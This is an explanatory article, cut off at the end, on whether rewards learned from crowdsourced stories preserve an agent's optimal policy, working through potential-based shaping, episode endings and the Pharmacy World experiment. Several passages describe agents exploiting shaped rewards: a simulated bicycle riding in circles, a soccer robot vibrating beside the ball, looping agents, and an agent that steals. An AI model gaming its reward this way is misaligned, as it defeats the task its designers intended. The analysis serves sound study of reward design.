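# Whether rewards learned from stories preserve an agent's optimal policy

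## Rewards, optimal policies and the theorem on potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by giving it numerical rewards for the results of its actions. The designer chooses what earns a reward, and the agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much as it can. Rewards written this way tend to leave things out. Theft is the quickest way to bring medicine home, so an agent rewarded only for doing that "might go to the pharmacy, steal the drugs and run away", as Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech put it in Vice's *AI can learn values from reading*.

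Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed filling the gap with stories in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016). Their system, Quixote, condenses many people's accounts of an errand into a plot graph, which contains the usual events and rules on their order. It then lays out the stories that the graph allows as a tree and adds a reward for actions that follow one of them. With that extra reward, the agent pays for the medicine. *Towards learning from stories* uses the same technique and tests it in a small simulated grid named Pharmacy World.

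The stories may have guided the agent towards a good way of doing the job it already had, or they may have given it a different job, one in which paying is part of the goal. A theorem from 1999 makes this distinction precise by identifying the extra rewards that can guide an agent without ever changing its goal.

### States, actions and returns

In a toy version of the errand, with invented numbers, the agent stands in the shop with empty hands. It can grab the medicine and walk home, which takes two steps, or join the queue, pay and walk home, which takes three. The only reward is 10, for arriving home with the medicine.

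A state is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough that knowing the past adds nothing to predicting what happens next. If it matters later whether the agent paid for the medicine, "in the street with medicine" is not a complete state, because it leaves out whether the agent paid. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and a policy is a rule that determines which action it takes in each state. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

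The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. If R₁ is the reward on the first step, R₂ on the second and so on, the return of an episode is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, theft has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and paying has a return of 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible returns.

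The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. Q* is the Q-value when the policy followed afterwards is the best one available. In the shop, Q*(grab) is 9 and Q*(queue) is 8.1. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q* in every state, so in this errand it steals. Stealing has the higher value, by 0.9, only because queueing takes one step longer.

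The reward of 10 for delivery is the task reward, written R. A shaping reward, written F, is anything the designer adds to R during training, usually to speed up learning. In a large world, an agent that acts at random may take a very long time to bring any medicine home, and until it does, it has no reward to tell it which actions are better. Small rewards along the way give it something to learn from. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, describes this as training on one problem and evaluating on another, because the agent learns from R + F but the designer judges the result by R. This is a problem when a policy that is best for R + F is not best for R.

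### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known case of this trouble involves a simulated bicycle. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a popular account in Danish, describes the first half of the work, learning to balance. At each time step the agent received the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the bicycle's lean, and the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. The only signal was a punishment for falling. After about 500 falls, on average, the agent could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

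Riding to a particular place was harder, and Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, studied balancing and riding to a goal together. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. In the passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius near its starting point. They recognised that the agent earned reward on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half, so it could keep collecting reward without ever arriving.

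Klassen reduces the fault to four positions in a row with the goal beyond the last. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, the move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. A bonus then adds 3 to each move to the right between positions. The direct route earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a move right followed by a move back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat the pair as often as it likes. After 107 repetitions, it has earned more than the direct route gives, without reaching the goal. There is no best time to leave for the goal, because one more repetition beforehand always adds 1 to the total.

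Discounting limits the reward an agent can collect from such a loop, but does not necessarily make the loop harmless. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculated this limit for a bonus that equals the agent's progress towards the goal when it advances and zero when it retreats. In their small grid mazes, with γ = 0.99, moving back and forth for ever between two neighbouring cells takes six actions a round, because the agent has to turn, and earns a total discounted bonus of about 2.0. This is of the same order as the return for reaching the goal. They trained 20 agents with this bonus, ten on each of two mazes, for three million steps each. None learned the task, and the final policies went round in loops in nearly every episode. When they gave 20 more agents the same distances in the form that the 1999 theorem prescribes, only three failed.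 Failed training runs do not by themselves establish which policy is optimal, since a learner can miss the optimum for many reasons, but here the agents' behaviour is consistent with the calculated value of the loop.

In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) retell a case of the same fault, in which a soccer robot earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Granting each bonus only once stops the vibrating, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus for a milestone can still change which course of action is best. For example, an agent cannot repeatedly collect a one-time bonus for paying at the pharmacy, but the bonus may still change which of the two routes home ranks higher.

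### The theorem and its proof

What the bicycle lacked was a charge for riding away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned that observation into a general recipe. Attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. When an action a takes the agent from s to a next state s′, let the shaping reward be

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without the γ, the potential works like altitude. The agent gains reward equal to any rise in potential and loses reward equal to any fall, so its shaping rewards sum to zero when it returns to its starting state. The γ is there because the agent receives the reward for the next state's potential one step before it gives that potential up, and each step of delay discounts a reward by a factor of γ.

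The theorem is that, for any potential, a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R alone. When γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, this holds in tasks that never end, with no further conditions. When γ equals 1, Klassen adds the usual regularity condition that every policy must eventually reach an end state that gives no further reward.

The proof takes only a few lines. It starts from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the value of what comes next:

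Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ].

Here E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and take it away again, placing the subtraction inside the maximum. That placement is legitimate because Φ(s′) is the same for every a′ and so cannot affect which of them is largest. The result is

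Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ].

The two terms after R are exactly F. Write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), and the line becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ].

This is the Bellman equation of the task with the shaping reward added. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so Q̂ must be the optimal Q-value of the shaped task. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and any action that was best before remains best. If the shop in the toy errand has a potential of 4, the value of theft drops from 9 to 5 and that of queueing from 8.1 to 4.1, so theft still leads by 0.9.

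As Klassen remarks, the same subtraction works for the value of any policy, optimal or not. Shaping of this form therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies from any given starting state, along with the gaps between their values, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds whether or not the potential correctly estimates how promising a state is. The quality of the potential does affect learning, however. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. Klassen shows that it would make the optimal value zero everywhere in the shaped task, leaving very little to learn. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared potentials in a maze where a line of lava with one opening blocks the way. The optimal policy was the same for all three groups of agents, but those with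 a potential built from the shortest path around the lava ended with a success rate of 93 per cent, against 76 per cent for agents without shaping and 61 per cent for agents whose potential was the straight-line distance.

### The telescoping sum

A second proof follows the agent along a path instead of looking at one decision. Add up the shaping rewards of an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, each with its discount. Every potential in the middle occurs twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the discounts match. Everything cancels except the two ends:

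F₁ + γF₂ + … + γ^(N−1)F_N = γ^NΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. To see it in numbers, give the four positions in Klassen's row the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, give the goal a potential of 0, and set γ to 0.9. The direct ride then produces these shaping rewards:

| Move | Shaping reward | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position to second | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
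| Second to third | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.16 |
| Third to fourth | 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1 | 0.81 | 1.701 |
| Fourth to goal | 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 | 0.729 | −6.561 |

The contributions add up to zero, which is minus the potential of the first position. Suppose the agent moves right and back again before it sets off. The move back earns 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3, which is −2.7 after one step of discounting and cancels the 2.7 from the move right. The agent then makes the journey in the table two steps later, and the shaping rewards for that journey still add up to zero. The detour therefore adds no shaping reward, but it adds two move penalties and delays the 100.

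Bahrpeyma warns that a loop can earn some shaping reward, contrary to a loose version of this argument. If a state has a potential of −10, a two-step loop back to it earns (1 − 0.81) × 10 = 1.9. But the agent gains nothing overall, because the loop also delays the credit of 10 it receives at the end, when the potential rises to zero, and discounting reduces that credit to 8.1. The total is 10 with or without the loop.

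### What the converse rules out

The second half of the theorem concerns shaping rewards that no potential can produce. For any such reward F, there exist transition probabilities and a task reward for which every policy that is optimal with F added is suboptimal for the task alone. Ng and colleagues write in their abstract that any transformation other than potential-based shaping "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process. They make one exception for multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, which changes only the units.

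The adversary chooses the environment after F is fixed, and so can design one in which F changes the optimal policy. Suppose two routes of the same length connect the same two states, and F adds up to 1 more along the left route than along the right. No potential could produce this difference, because a telescoped sum depends only on the endpoints and the number of steps. If the adversary sets the task reward so that the right route is better by 0.5, adding F makes the left route better by 0.5 and changes the optimal policy. The same F would not change the optimal policy if the right route were better by 5.

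So the converse does not establish that a reward of the wrong form changes the optimal policy in the environment at hand. In the toy errand, a bonus of 2 for paying has the wrong form. It arrives on the second step and adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the return of the honest route, which then beats theft by 9.9 to 9. If delivery is worth 30 instead of 10, theft has a return of 27 and paying reaches only 24.3 + 1.8 = 26.1, so the same bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

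Bahrpeyma notes that the converse means only that no other form of shaping is safe for every possible environment, though people sometimes take it to mean that all useful shaping must come from a potential. Later work has found wider classes of safe rewards by assuming more about the setting. If the formula for a reward learned from stories shows that it derives from a potential, and the episodes end in the right way, the optimal policy is preserved and there is no need to examine the environment. If the reward does not derive from a potential, someone has to work out the returns to determine whether the optimal policy is preserved.

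### How episodes end

The phrase "in the right way" conceals a condition that caused confusion for years. The pharmacy errand stops when the agent gets home, and most tasks in practice stop somewhere. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, looked at what telescoping leaves behind in that case. If U is the return of an episode under the task reward alone, the return with shaping is

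U + γ^NΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀),

where s_N is the state in which the episode stops, after N steps. The last term is harmless, because the agent does not choose where it starts. The middle term is another matter. The agent's actions decide where the episode ends, and also when.

His example has two possible endings. From one state, a first action leads to an ending with reward 0 and a second action to an ending with reward 100, so the second action is optimal. The first ending has a potential of 1,000, the second a potential of 10, and the state before them a potential of 0. With shaping, the first action yields 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ. At γ = 0.9 these are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the first action. The optimal policy changes in this way for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though the shaping reward has exactly the form that the theorem requires.

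The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. Earlier versions of this condition came close but did not remove the leftover term. Grześ recounts in his conference slides that the 1999 paper required zero shaping reward for actions taken in the goal, and that his own doctoral thesis required zero shaping reward for the step into the goal. If the last step earns no shaping reward, the agent keeps what it gained by reaching a high potential just before the end, so the problem has only moved back by one state. With a potential of zero at the end, the shaping reward for the last step cancels that gain.

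The potential must be zero in whatever state an episode ends, including when a time limit cuts the episode short. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that continue through it. If the time limit is long enough, breaking this condition has little effect. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential unchanged when their limit of 324 steps ran out, because 0.99 to the power of 324 is about 0.04 and the leftover term is correspondingly small.

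Without discounting, shaping preserves the optimal policy if all endings have the same potential, since each episode then gains the same constant. With discounting, a shared potential guarantees this only if it is zero, because it is multiplied by γ^N, which shrinks as the number of steps N grows. Suppose that in the toy errand home has a potential of −20, however the agent gets there, and the shop has a potential of 0. Theft takes two steps and adds 0.81 × (−20) = −16.2, for a total of −7.2. Paying takes three steps and adds 0.729 × (−20) = −14.58, for a total of −6.48. The agent now pays, but only because the slower route discounts the negative potential at home more heavily. Episode length also matters when a constant reward is added to every step. In a task that never ends, this is equivalent to a constant potential and preserves the optimal policy, but in one that ends it can favour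 longer episodes.

The theorem concerns only the optimal policy, so shaping that meets the correct condition can still have awkward effects while the agent is learning. In the lava maze, every potential was negative and every ending had a potential of zero, so stepping into the lava earned a positive shaping reward of about 0.5 halfway along the path, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. This evens out over a whole episode, and dying is never optimal, but an agent early in training cannot foresee how a whole episode will go. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that 53 per cent of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in the lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 23 per cent without shaping.

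### No change, tie-breaking and overriding

When the shaping reward does not satisfy the theorem's condition, the comparison of returns can have several outcomes. In the toy errand, a story reward that adds 0.5 for paying can produce all of them when only the discount factor varies.

With γ = 0.9, stealing is worth 9 and paying is worth 8.1 + 0.45 = 8.55, so the agent still steals. The bonus narrows the gap, but the policy that was optimal for the task is still the only optimal one.

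With γ = 1, delay does not reduce the return, and theft and paying each earn 10 under the task reward. The bonus raises the return from paying to 10.5, which breaks the tie between two policies that were both optimal for the task. The designer loses nothing by this, as measured by the task reward.

With γ = 0.99, theft has a return of 9.9 under the task reward and paying has 9.801. The bonus raises the return from paying to about 10.3. This change is overriding because it makes paying optimal even though paying has a lower return under the task reward alone. The agent gives up 0.099 of task return, about one per cent, but the size of the loss does not affect the classification. A bonus of exactly 0.1 would make the two routes equal, and that would also count as overriding, because paying would become optimal when it is not optimal under the task reward.

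Ties are fragile. They depend on the designer not penalizing delay, or on some other exact coincidence in the rewards, and a slight discount turns a change that seems harmless into one that overrides the task. This matters when judging real systems, where the discount factor is often a technical setting that nobody chose with ethics in mind.

A potential-based reward that meets the ending condition can cause neither sort of change. It shifts the returns from theft and paying by the same amount, so it cannot even break a tie, though it may influence which of two tied policies a learner finds first. This makes the theorem attractive to someone who trusts the task reward, but an obstacle for someone who wants stories to stop an agent from stealing. If theft is the best policy under the task reward, it remains the best policy under every reward that the theorem covers, however many honest customers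 appeared in the stories.

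## Pharmacy World: a story reward that makes buying beat stealing

The agent in Pharmacy World learned to buy its medicine. If stealing was the best policy under the task reward, then either the reward that taught the agent to buy lacks the form the theorem requires, or the episodes end in a way the theorem does not allow. Finding out which requires tracing the procedure that turns stories into rewards, which starts with people describing ordinary errands.

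### From stories to a plot graph

Programs that reason about everyday situations need a lot of knowledge that people take for granted, and writing it out by hand is slow. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, mention a simple model of restaurant behaviour with 87 rules and a game about a school dance with more than 5,000. They instead hired anonymous workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to write stories about familiar situations, such as a meal at a fast-food restaurant or a date at the cinema. The workers had to call each character by name, put one activity in each sentence and use simple grammar, because the language software of the time handled free prose poorly.

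Two people rarely describe an errand in the same words or mention the same steps. One restaurant story has John driving there, standing in line and ordering, while another begins with Mary looking at the menu. The program therefore groups sentences that seem to describe the same activity, and each group becomes an event. It compares the sentences' grammatical structure, the meanings of their words, and how far through its story each sentence comes. The position helps to separate waiting in line for cinema tickets from waiting in line for popcorn, which a worker may describe in identical words.

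Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl (2012), in *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, describe how their system, Scheherazade, arranges these events in a plot graph. If one event comes before another in a large enough share of the stories (they set the threshold at 0.6), the system adds a precedence relation to the graph, which requires that order. The system also marks two events as mutually exclusive, meaning that they never occur in the same story, if their mutual information is high enough and the presence of one predicts the absence of the other. Mutual information is zero when two events occur independently and grows as either better predicts the other.

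Sometimes the data give both a precedence relation and an exclusion for the same pair of events. The second event could then never happen, because it must follow the first but is excluded once the first has happened. Scheherazade resolves the contradiction by making both events optional, unless the graph contains an alternative to the first event that also leads to the second. An event can happen next once all its required predecessors have happened, except those excluded by earlier events in the story.

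Li and his co-authors built a plot graph of a bank robbery, with 31 events, from 60 stories after correcting the groups of sentences by hand. Once the robber pulls out a gun, he can no longer hand the teller a note, and several events that depended on the note disappear too. A brute-force search found at least 149,148 sequences that the graph permits. Li and colleagues point out that a plot graph separates permitted sequences from forbidden ones but does not rank the permitted ones. A reward has to rank them, because every sequence receives a total reward.

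The group then used such graphs to write new stories. In a large evaluation, *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013) found these stories comparable in quality to simple stories written by untrained people. Quixote reuses the plot graph to train an agent.

### A tree that records how far the story has got

A plot graph is compact, but it doesn't track where an agent is in a particular story, so Quixote expands the graph into a trajectory tree. The root is the beginning, each branch adds one event, and each path from the root to a leaf is one complete story. If the graph lets people visit the bank and the clinic in either order, one branch of the tree starts with the bank and another with the clinic. The same event can occur at many nodes, but only one sequence of events leads to each node.

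The agent's state includes its current node in the tree. When an action matches an event on one of the branches ahead, the agent receives a reward and moves to the new node. Otherwise, it stays at its current node.

Harrison and Riedl (2016) explain in *Learning From Stories* that they wanted this record because stories often include actions that can be repeated, such as entering a building. An agent rewarded for entering a building, with no record of having done so, may go in and out forever, much as the bicycle rode in circles. With the tree, the first entry moves the agent to a node where the next events are different, so a second entry earns nothing.

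Including the node also makes the state complete, since late events in a story may depend on early ones. But it makes the problem larger, because the agent must learn what to do in each part of the world for each position in the tree. Harrison and Riedl note that the problem's size grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

### The experiment

*Towards learning from stories* describes Pharmacy World as a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent can move, enter and leave buildings, and obtain objects. The bank has money, the doctor's office and the clinic have prescriptions, and the pharmacy has strong and weak versions of the drugs. The agent needs money and a prescription to buy the strong drugs, but only money to buy the weak ones. It can also steal money from the bank and drugs from the pharmacy, but it can't steal a prescription.

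An episode ends when the agent returns to the house with either the strong or the weak drugs, though the strong ones better satisfy the stated goal. To get a prescription, the agent must undergo an examination, which fails with probability 0.25. The weak drugs are included because an agent that failed to get a prescription could otherwise finish only by stealing.

The researchers drew the plot graph for this experiment by hand instead of having Scheherazade learn it from crowdsourced stories, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of misread or misordered events. The graph has 13 events, from leaving the house to going home, and generates 213 stories, which form a tree of 827 nodes. The researchers also matched the nodes to situations in the grid by hand. Most events corresponded directly to actions, but getting or not getting a prescription did not, because the agent chooses only whether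 to be examined, so they attached the reward for those events to the result of the examination.

They set the reward for each event by multiplying a base value of 10 by the share of stories that contain it, so an event in every story is worth 10 and one in half the stories is worth 5. Everything else the agent does has a reward of −1. The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the Q-value of each action in each state and updates its estimates after every step. At first the agent chose a random action 80 per cent of the time, and this share slowly fell over 200,000 episodes. They did not discount future rewards (γ = 1).

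An examination can fail, so the final policy can lead to three different trajectories. The probabilities in the table follow from the failure rate of 0.25, and the last column shows how many plot graph events each trajectory contains.

| Examinations | Chance | What the agent does | Story events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at the clinic | 75% | Clinic, bank, pharmacy for the strong drugs, home | 8 |
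| Fails at the clinic, succeeds at the doctor's office | 18.75% | Clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy for the strong drugs, home | 10 |
| Fails at both | 6.25% | Clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy for the weak drugs, home | 10 |

All three belong to the stories that the graph allows, which was the researchers' test of success. *Towards learning from stories* does not report training a second agent without the stories for comparison. It is reasonable to infer that such an agent would steal, because the world is laid out so that stealing takes the fewest actions, but this depends on the agent's reward.

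### Choosing a task reward for comparison

The published reward is a single function with no separate parts for the task and the stories. Even arriving home earns a reward only because going home is an event in the plot graph. Whether the stories changed the optimal policy therefore depends on what we assume the agent would have been trying to achieve without them.

The natural task reward for the comparison is −1 for every step until the agent is home with the drugs. If the agent were rewarded only for delivery, then with γ equal to 1 it would have no reason to hurry, and so no reason to steal to save actions. The researchers expected it to steal for that reason, so they must have had some penalty for delay in mind. Georgia Tech's announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, describes the robot's job as collecting a prescription "as quickly as possible", and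 the published reward already subtracts 1 for each ordinary step. A fixed bonus for delivery can be left out because it would add the same amount to every completed errand.

Even if the cost of delay is counted as part of the story reward rather than the task, stealing is still better for the task because of the stated preference for the strong drugs. The examination is the only action that can fail in Pharmacy World, so a thief always comes home with the strong version, while the learned policy comes home with the weak version one time in 16. If the strong drugs are worth 10 and the weak ones 5, theft has a task return of 10 and the learned policy about 9.69. Stealing and buying would tie, with the stories merely breaking the tie, only if neither speed nor strength counted. Using the cost per step is the simpler way to calculate the difference.

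### When buying beats stealing

The paper does not give the route lengths, so this example uses invented lengths of 8 steps for theft and 20 for buying. The thief completes one story event, which is leaving the house. Its later arrival at the pharmacy earns nothing, because the pharmacy visit comes after the bank visit in the tree. The buyer completes the eight events in the first row of the table.

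Under the task reward alone, theft has a return of −8 and buying −20, so theft is optimal. Now let every story event earn b in place of the usual −1. The returns become

theft: b − 7

buying: 8b − 12.

Buying is better when 7b > 5, or b > 5/7 (about 0.71). At b = 10, theft returns 3 and buying returns 68. The story reward has made buying optimal even though it takes 12 more steps than necessary, so this is an overriding change.

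Weighting the events by how common they are makes little difference here. Both routes include leaving the house, so the reward for that event cancels. Buying then beats stealing if its seven other events earn more than 5 in total. With a base value of 10, those events only need to occur, on average, in slightly more than 7 per cent of the stories.

Distance matters more. A route of N steps with k story events has a return of (b + 1)k − N, so buying beats stealing only if its extra events, worth b + 1 each, add up to more than its extra steps. If the bank and the clinic were so far away that buying took 100 steps, buying would win only for b above 85/7, or about 12.1. An agent with the published base value of 10 would go back to stealing, even if every event had its full weight.

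### Why the endings are at fault

The story reward has exactly the form that the theorem requires, though it looks like the kind of bonus that the theorem rules out, since it rewards events and never subtracts reward.

The agent receives a reward r(n) on reaching node n of the tree. The task reward on that step would have been −1, so the shaping reward (the published reward minus the task reward) is r(n) + 1. On every other step the two rewards are equal, so the shaping reward is zero. We can define a potential Φ(n) for each node as the sum of the shaping rewards along the path from the root to n, because only one path leads to each node. If several paths with different totals led to the same node, Φ(n) would not have a single value.

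When the agent moves from a node n to the next node n′, the potential rises by r(n′) + 1, which is the shaping reward for that step. When the agent does anything else, its node and its potential stay the same, and the shaping reward is zero. So on every step

F = Φ(n′) − Φ(n),

where n′ is n itself if the story has not advanced. This is potential-based shaping with γ equal to 1. The random result of the examination makes no difference, because success and failure lead to different nodes and each has its own potential. With γ below 1 the match would fail, because the formula would then charge the agent (1 − γ)Φ(n) for every step it spends at node n, and the story reward makes no such charge.

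The agent can't gain reward by looping either. It never moves back towards the root, so walking in and out of the clinic leaves it at the same node and earns no shaping reward, while each step reduces its total reward by 1. A story has a finite number of events, and once they are finished, staying out only lowers the agent's total reward.

Grześ showed that when γ is 1, shaping adds only the last potential minus the first to an episode's return, so the optimal policy is preserved if all endings have the same potential. In Pharmacy World they don't. The root has a potential of zero, and with b = 10 each event adds 11. The thief gets home after one event, with a potential of 11, and the buyer after eight, with a potential of 88. Their returns are therefore −8 + 11 = 3 and −20 + 88 = 68, as before. Buying has the higher return only because it ends with a higher potential.

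Klassen describes a task from the 1999 paper that shows how close the story reward comes to being safe. An agent on a grid must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The state includes the number of flags collected, and the potential rises with that number, much as the potential in Pharmacy World rises along a story. The agent cannot finish without all four flags, so every successful episode ends with the same number collected. In Pharmacy World, however, the agent can finish the errand having done almost nothing in the story.

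The total would be the same if the agent received no story reward along the way and a single reward on arriving home, equal to the potential of its last node. Spreading the reward over the errand gives the agent earlier feedback on its progress, which may help it learn, but does not change which policy is optimal.

The reward contains no extra penalty for theft. In Pharmacy World, stealing earns −1, the same as any other step outside the story, although Georgia Tech's announcement describes rewarding some behaviours and punishing others. An agent that steals loses only the rewards for the story events it skips. Suppose the agent has reached the pharmacy with its money and prescription, and only has to buy the drugs and go home. When b is 10, those two events are worth 22 in shaping rewards. If a queue made buying more than 22 steps slower than stealing, the best policy would be to follow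 the story up to the counter and then steal.

*Towards learning from stories* presents some freedom of this kind as an advantage, since it lets the agent leave the plot graph "in extreme situations". How extreme a situation has to be depends on the size of the reward, which does not distinguish a long queue from an emergency.

### Failed examinations and longer stories

Failing to get a prescription is an event in the plot graph with its own nodes, so the agent earns a reward for reaching them. After a failure, the agent should try the other doctor and, if that fails too, buy the weak drugs, so it makes sense for the story to continue. But the failure also makes the story longer, and longer stories tend to earn the agent more reward.

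Suppose the clinic in the earlier example turns the agent away, and going to the doctor's office adds 6 steps, 2 of which are story events. The errand now has 26 steps and 10 events. With b = 10, its return is 100 − 16 = 84, compared with 68 when the first examination succeeds. The failure makes the errand longer but raises the return by 16. Weighting events by how often they occur in the stories can shrink this advantage. If success and failure at the clinic earn the same reward, the advantage disappears once the two events at the doctor's office average less than 2 each, meaning they occur in fewer than a fifth of the stories.

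In Pharmacy World this does no visible harm, because the agent cannot affect the result of an examination and both places fail equally often. If the clinic failed more often than the doctor's office, the agent would have a reason to try the clinic first, because it would be more likely to be turned away there. The learned policy does not seek a second examination after a successful one, either because the plot graph excludes that story or because the trip would lose more reward than it gains.

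The weights can themselves favour longer stories. There are no crowdsourced stories to count, so the share of stories that contain an event can only refer to the 213 that the graph generates, and these include different orderings of the same errands. If the bank errand and the medical errand have two events each and can overlap in any way, there are 6 possible orders. Adding a second examination, which has to follow the first, raises this to 15. A pattern that one author drew once then counts 15 times instead of 6, which gives its events more weight.

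This ranking among honest routes is a side effect. *Towards learning from stories* uses stories to define a space of acceptable behaviour, within which the agent is supposed to choose according to its surroundings. That idea gives no reason to prefer an errand with ten events to one with eight. But every event earns b + 1 more than an ordinary step, so the agent will prefer any permitted detour whose event rewards exceed its step penalties.

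### How large the reward should be

*Towards learning from stories* says its authors know of no definitive technique for choosing reward sizes. They write that it is hard to find a set of rewards that works in every environment because behaviour depends so heavily on the environment. The share of stories sets each event's relative weight, but a person still has to choose the base value. They used 10 because it produced acceptable policies in Pharmacy World, warned that this value was probably specific to that world, and left an automatic method to future work.

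Such a method may be hard to find because the reward has to be large enough to make buying better than stealing, but small enough to keep the agent from making unnecessary stops. With the illustrative numbers, a 20-step purchase requires b to be above 0.71. If the plot graph allows an unnecessary stop of 10 steps, 2 of which are story events, the stop adds 2b − 8 to the return, so the agent will make it whenever b is above 4. The agent therefore buys the drugs and goes straight home only when b is between 0.71 and 4. If buying takes 100 steps, b has to be above 12.1 to prevent theft, and every value that high also makes the agent take the unnecessary stop.

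## The same story reward rewritten so that it cannot change the optimal policy

In Pharmacy World, buying beats stealing only because the agent keeps its story reward when the errand ends. If the agent had to give the reward back at that point, every ending would have a potential of zero, as Grześ's condition requires, and no base value could change the optimal policy.

### Giving the reward back at the front door

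In the worked example, theft takes 8 steps and completes one story event, while buying takes 20 steps and completes eight events. Each step normally earns a reward of −1, and with the published base value of 10, completing an event adds 11 to that reward. Let the potential be the sum of these additions so far, except that it is zero when the agent is at home with the drugs.

Until the last step, the agent receives the same rewards as before. On arriving home, the thief loses the 11 it received for leaving the house, and the buyer loses the 77 it received for seven events. Going home is the buyer's eighth event, but it no longer earns a reward because the episode ends there.

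| | Theft | Buying |
|---|---|---|
| Task return | −8 | −20 |
| Story reward received on the way | +11 | +77 |
| Story reward returned on arriving home | −11 | −77 |
| Total return | −8 | −20 |
| Total return with the original story reward | 3 | 68 |

Theft is optimal again because it saves 12 steps. Raising the base value does not help the buyer. At a base value of 1,000, the buyer would collect 7,007 on the way and lose all of it at the door.

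Putting the story reward in potential form removes its unwanted effects along with the intended one. Under the original reward, a buyer that the clinic turned away had a return of 84, compared with 68 for a buyer that was not turned away, even though the first buyer's errand was six steps longer. In potential form, their returns are −26 and −20. An unnecessary ten-step stop now lowers the return by ten, however many story events it contains.

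Pharmacy World did not discount future rewards. When γ is below 1, the shaping reward has to be γΦ(n′) − Φ(n), where n and n′ are the agent's nodes in the trajectory tree before and after the step. If the story does not advance, n′ is the same as n, and the shaping reward is

γΦ(n) − Φ(n) = −(1 − γ)Φ(n).

The agent receives a penalty on every step that is not a story event, and the penalty grows as it completes more events. At γ = 0.99, an agent that has completed four events has a potential of 44 and loses 0.44 on each such step, in addition to the usual penalty of 1. The fifth event raises the potential to 55, so it earns 0.99 × 55 − 44 = 10.45 instead of 11.

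The charge offsets the effect of discounting. The agent gains its story reward early and loses it at the door, and discounting makes the later loss count for less than the early gain. In the example, the thief gains 10.89 for leaving the house, loses 0.11 on each of the next six steps and loses 11 on the eighth. After discounting, these sum to 10.89 − 0.64 − 10.25 = 0. The two returns then contain only the discounted step penalties, about −7.7 for theft and −18.2 for buying.

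Suppose a designer takes back the accumulated story reward when the agent goes home, but leaves out the per-step deduction that discounting requires. With a base value of 15, each event adds 16, and a buyer one step from home has 112 to give back. Going in loses that 112 plus 1 for the step, or 113. Staying outside forever loses 1 per step, a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99, so the best policy is never to go home. The missing deduction is 1.12 per step, a discounted total of 112. Including it raises the loss from staying outside to 212, so the agent goes in.

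This correction is easy to overlook. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* gives its absence as one reason that the language-model-generated rewards in its experiments are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Some of those rewards include a fixed penalty for stagnation, but this cannot replace a deduction that has to grow with the potential.

### Flags that the agent has to collect

The closest precedent for a story written as a potential function is a task from Ng and his co-authors in which an agent collects four flags in order on its way to a goal. As Klassen describes it, each attempted move on the grid succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the agent in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of -1, and rewards are not discounted.

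The potential is an estimate of the cost still to come:

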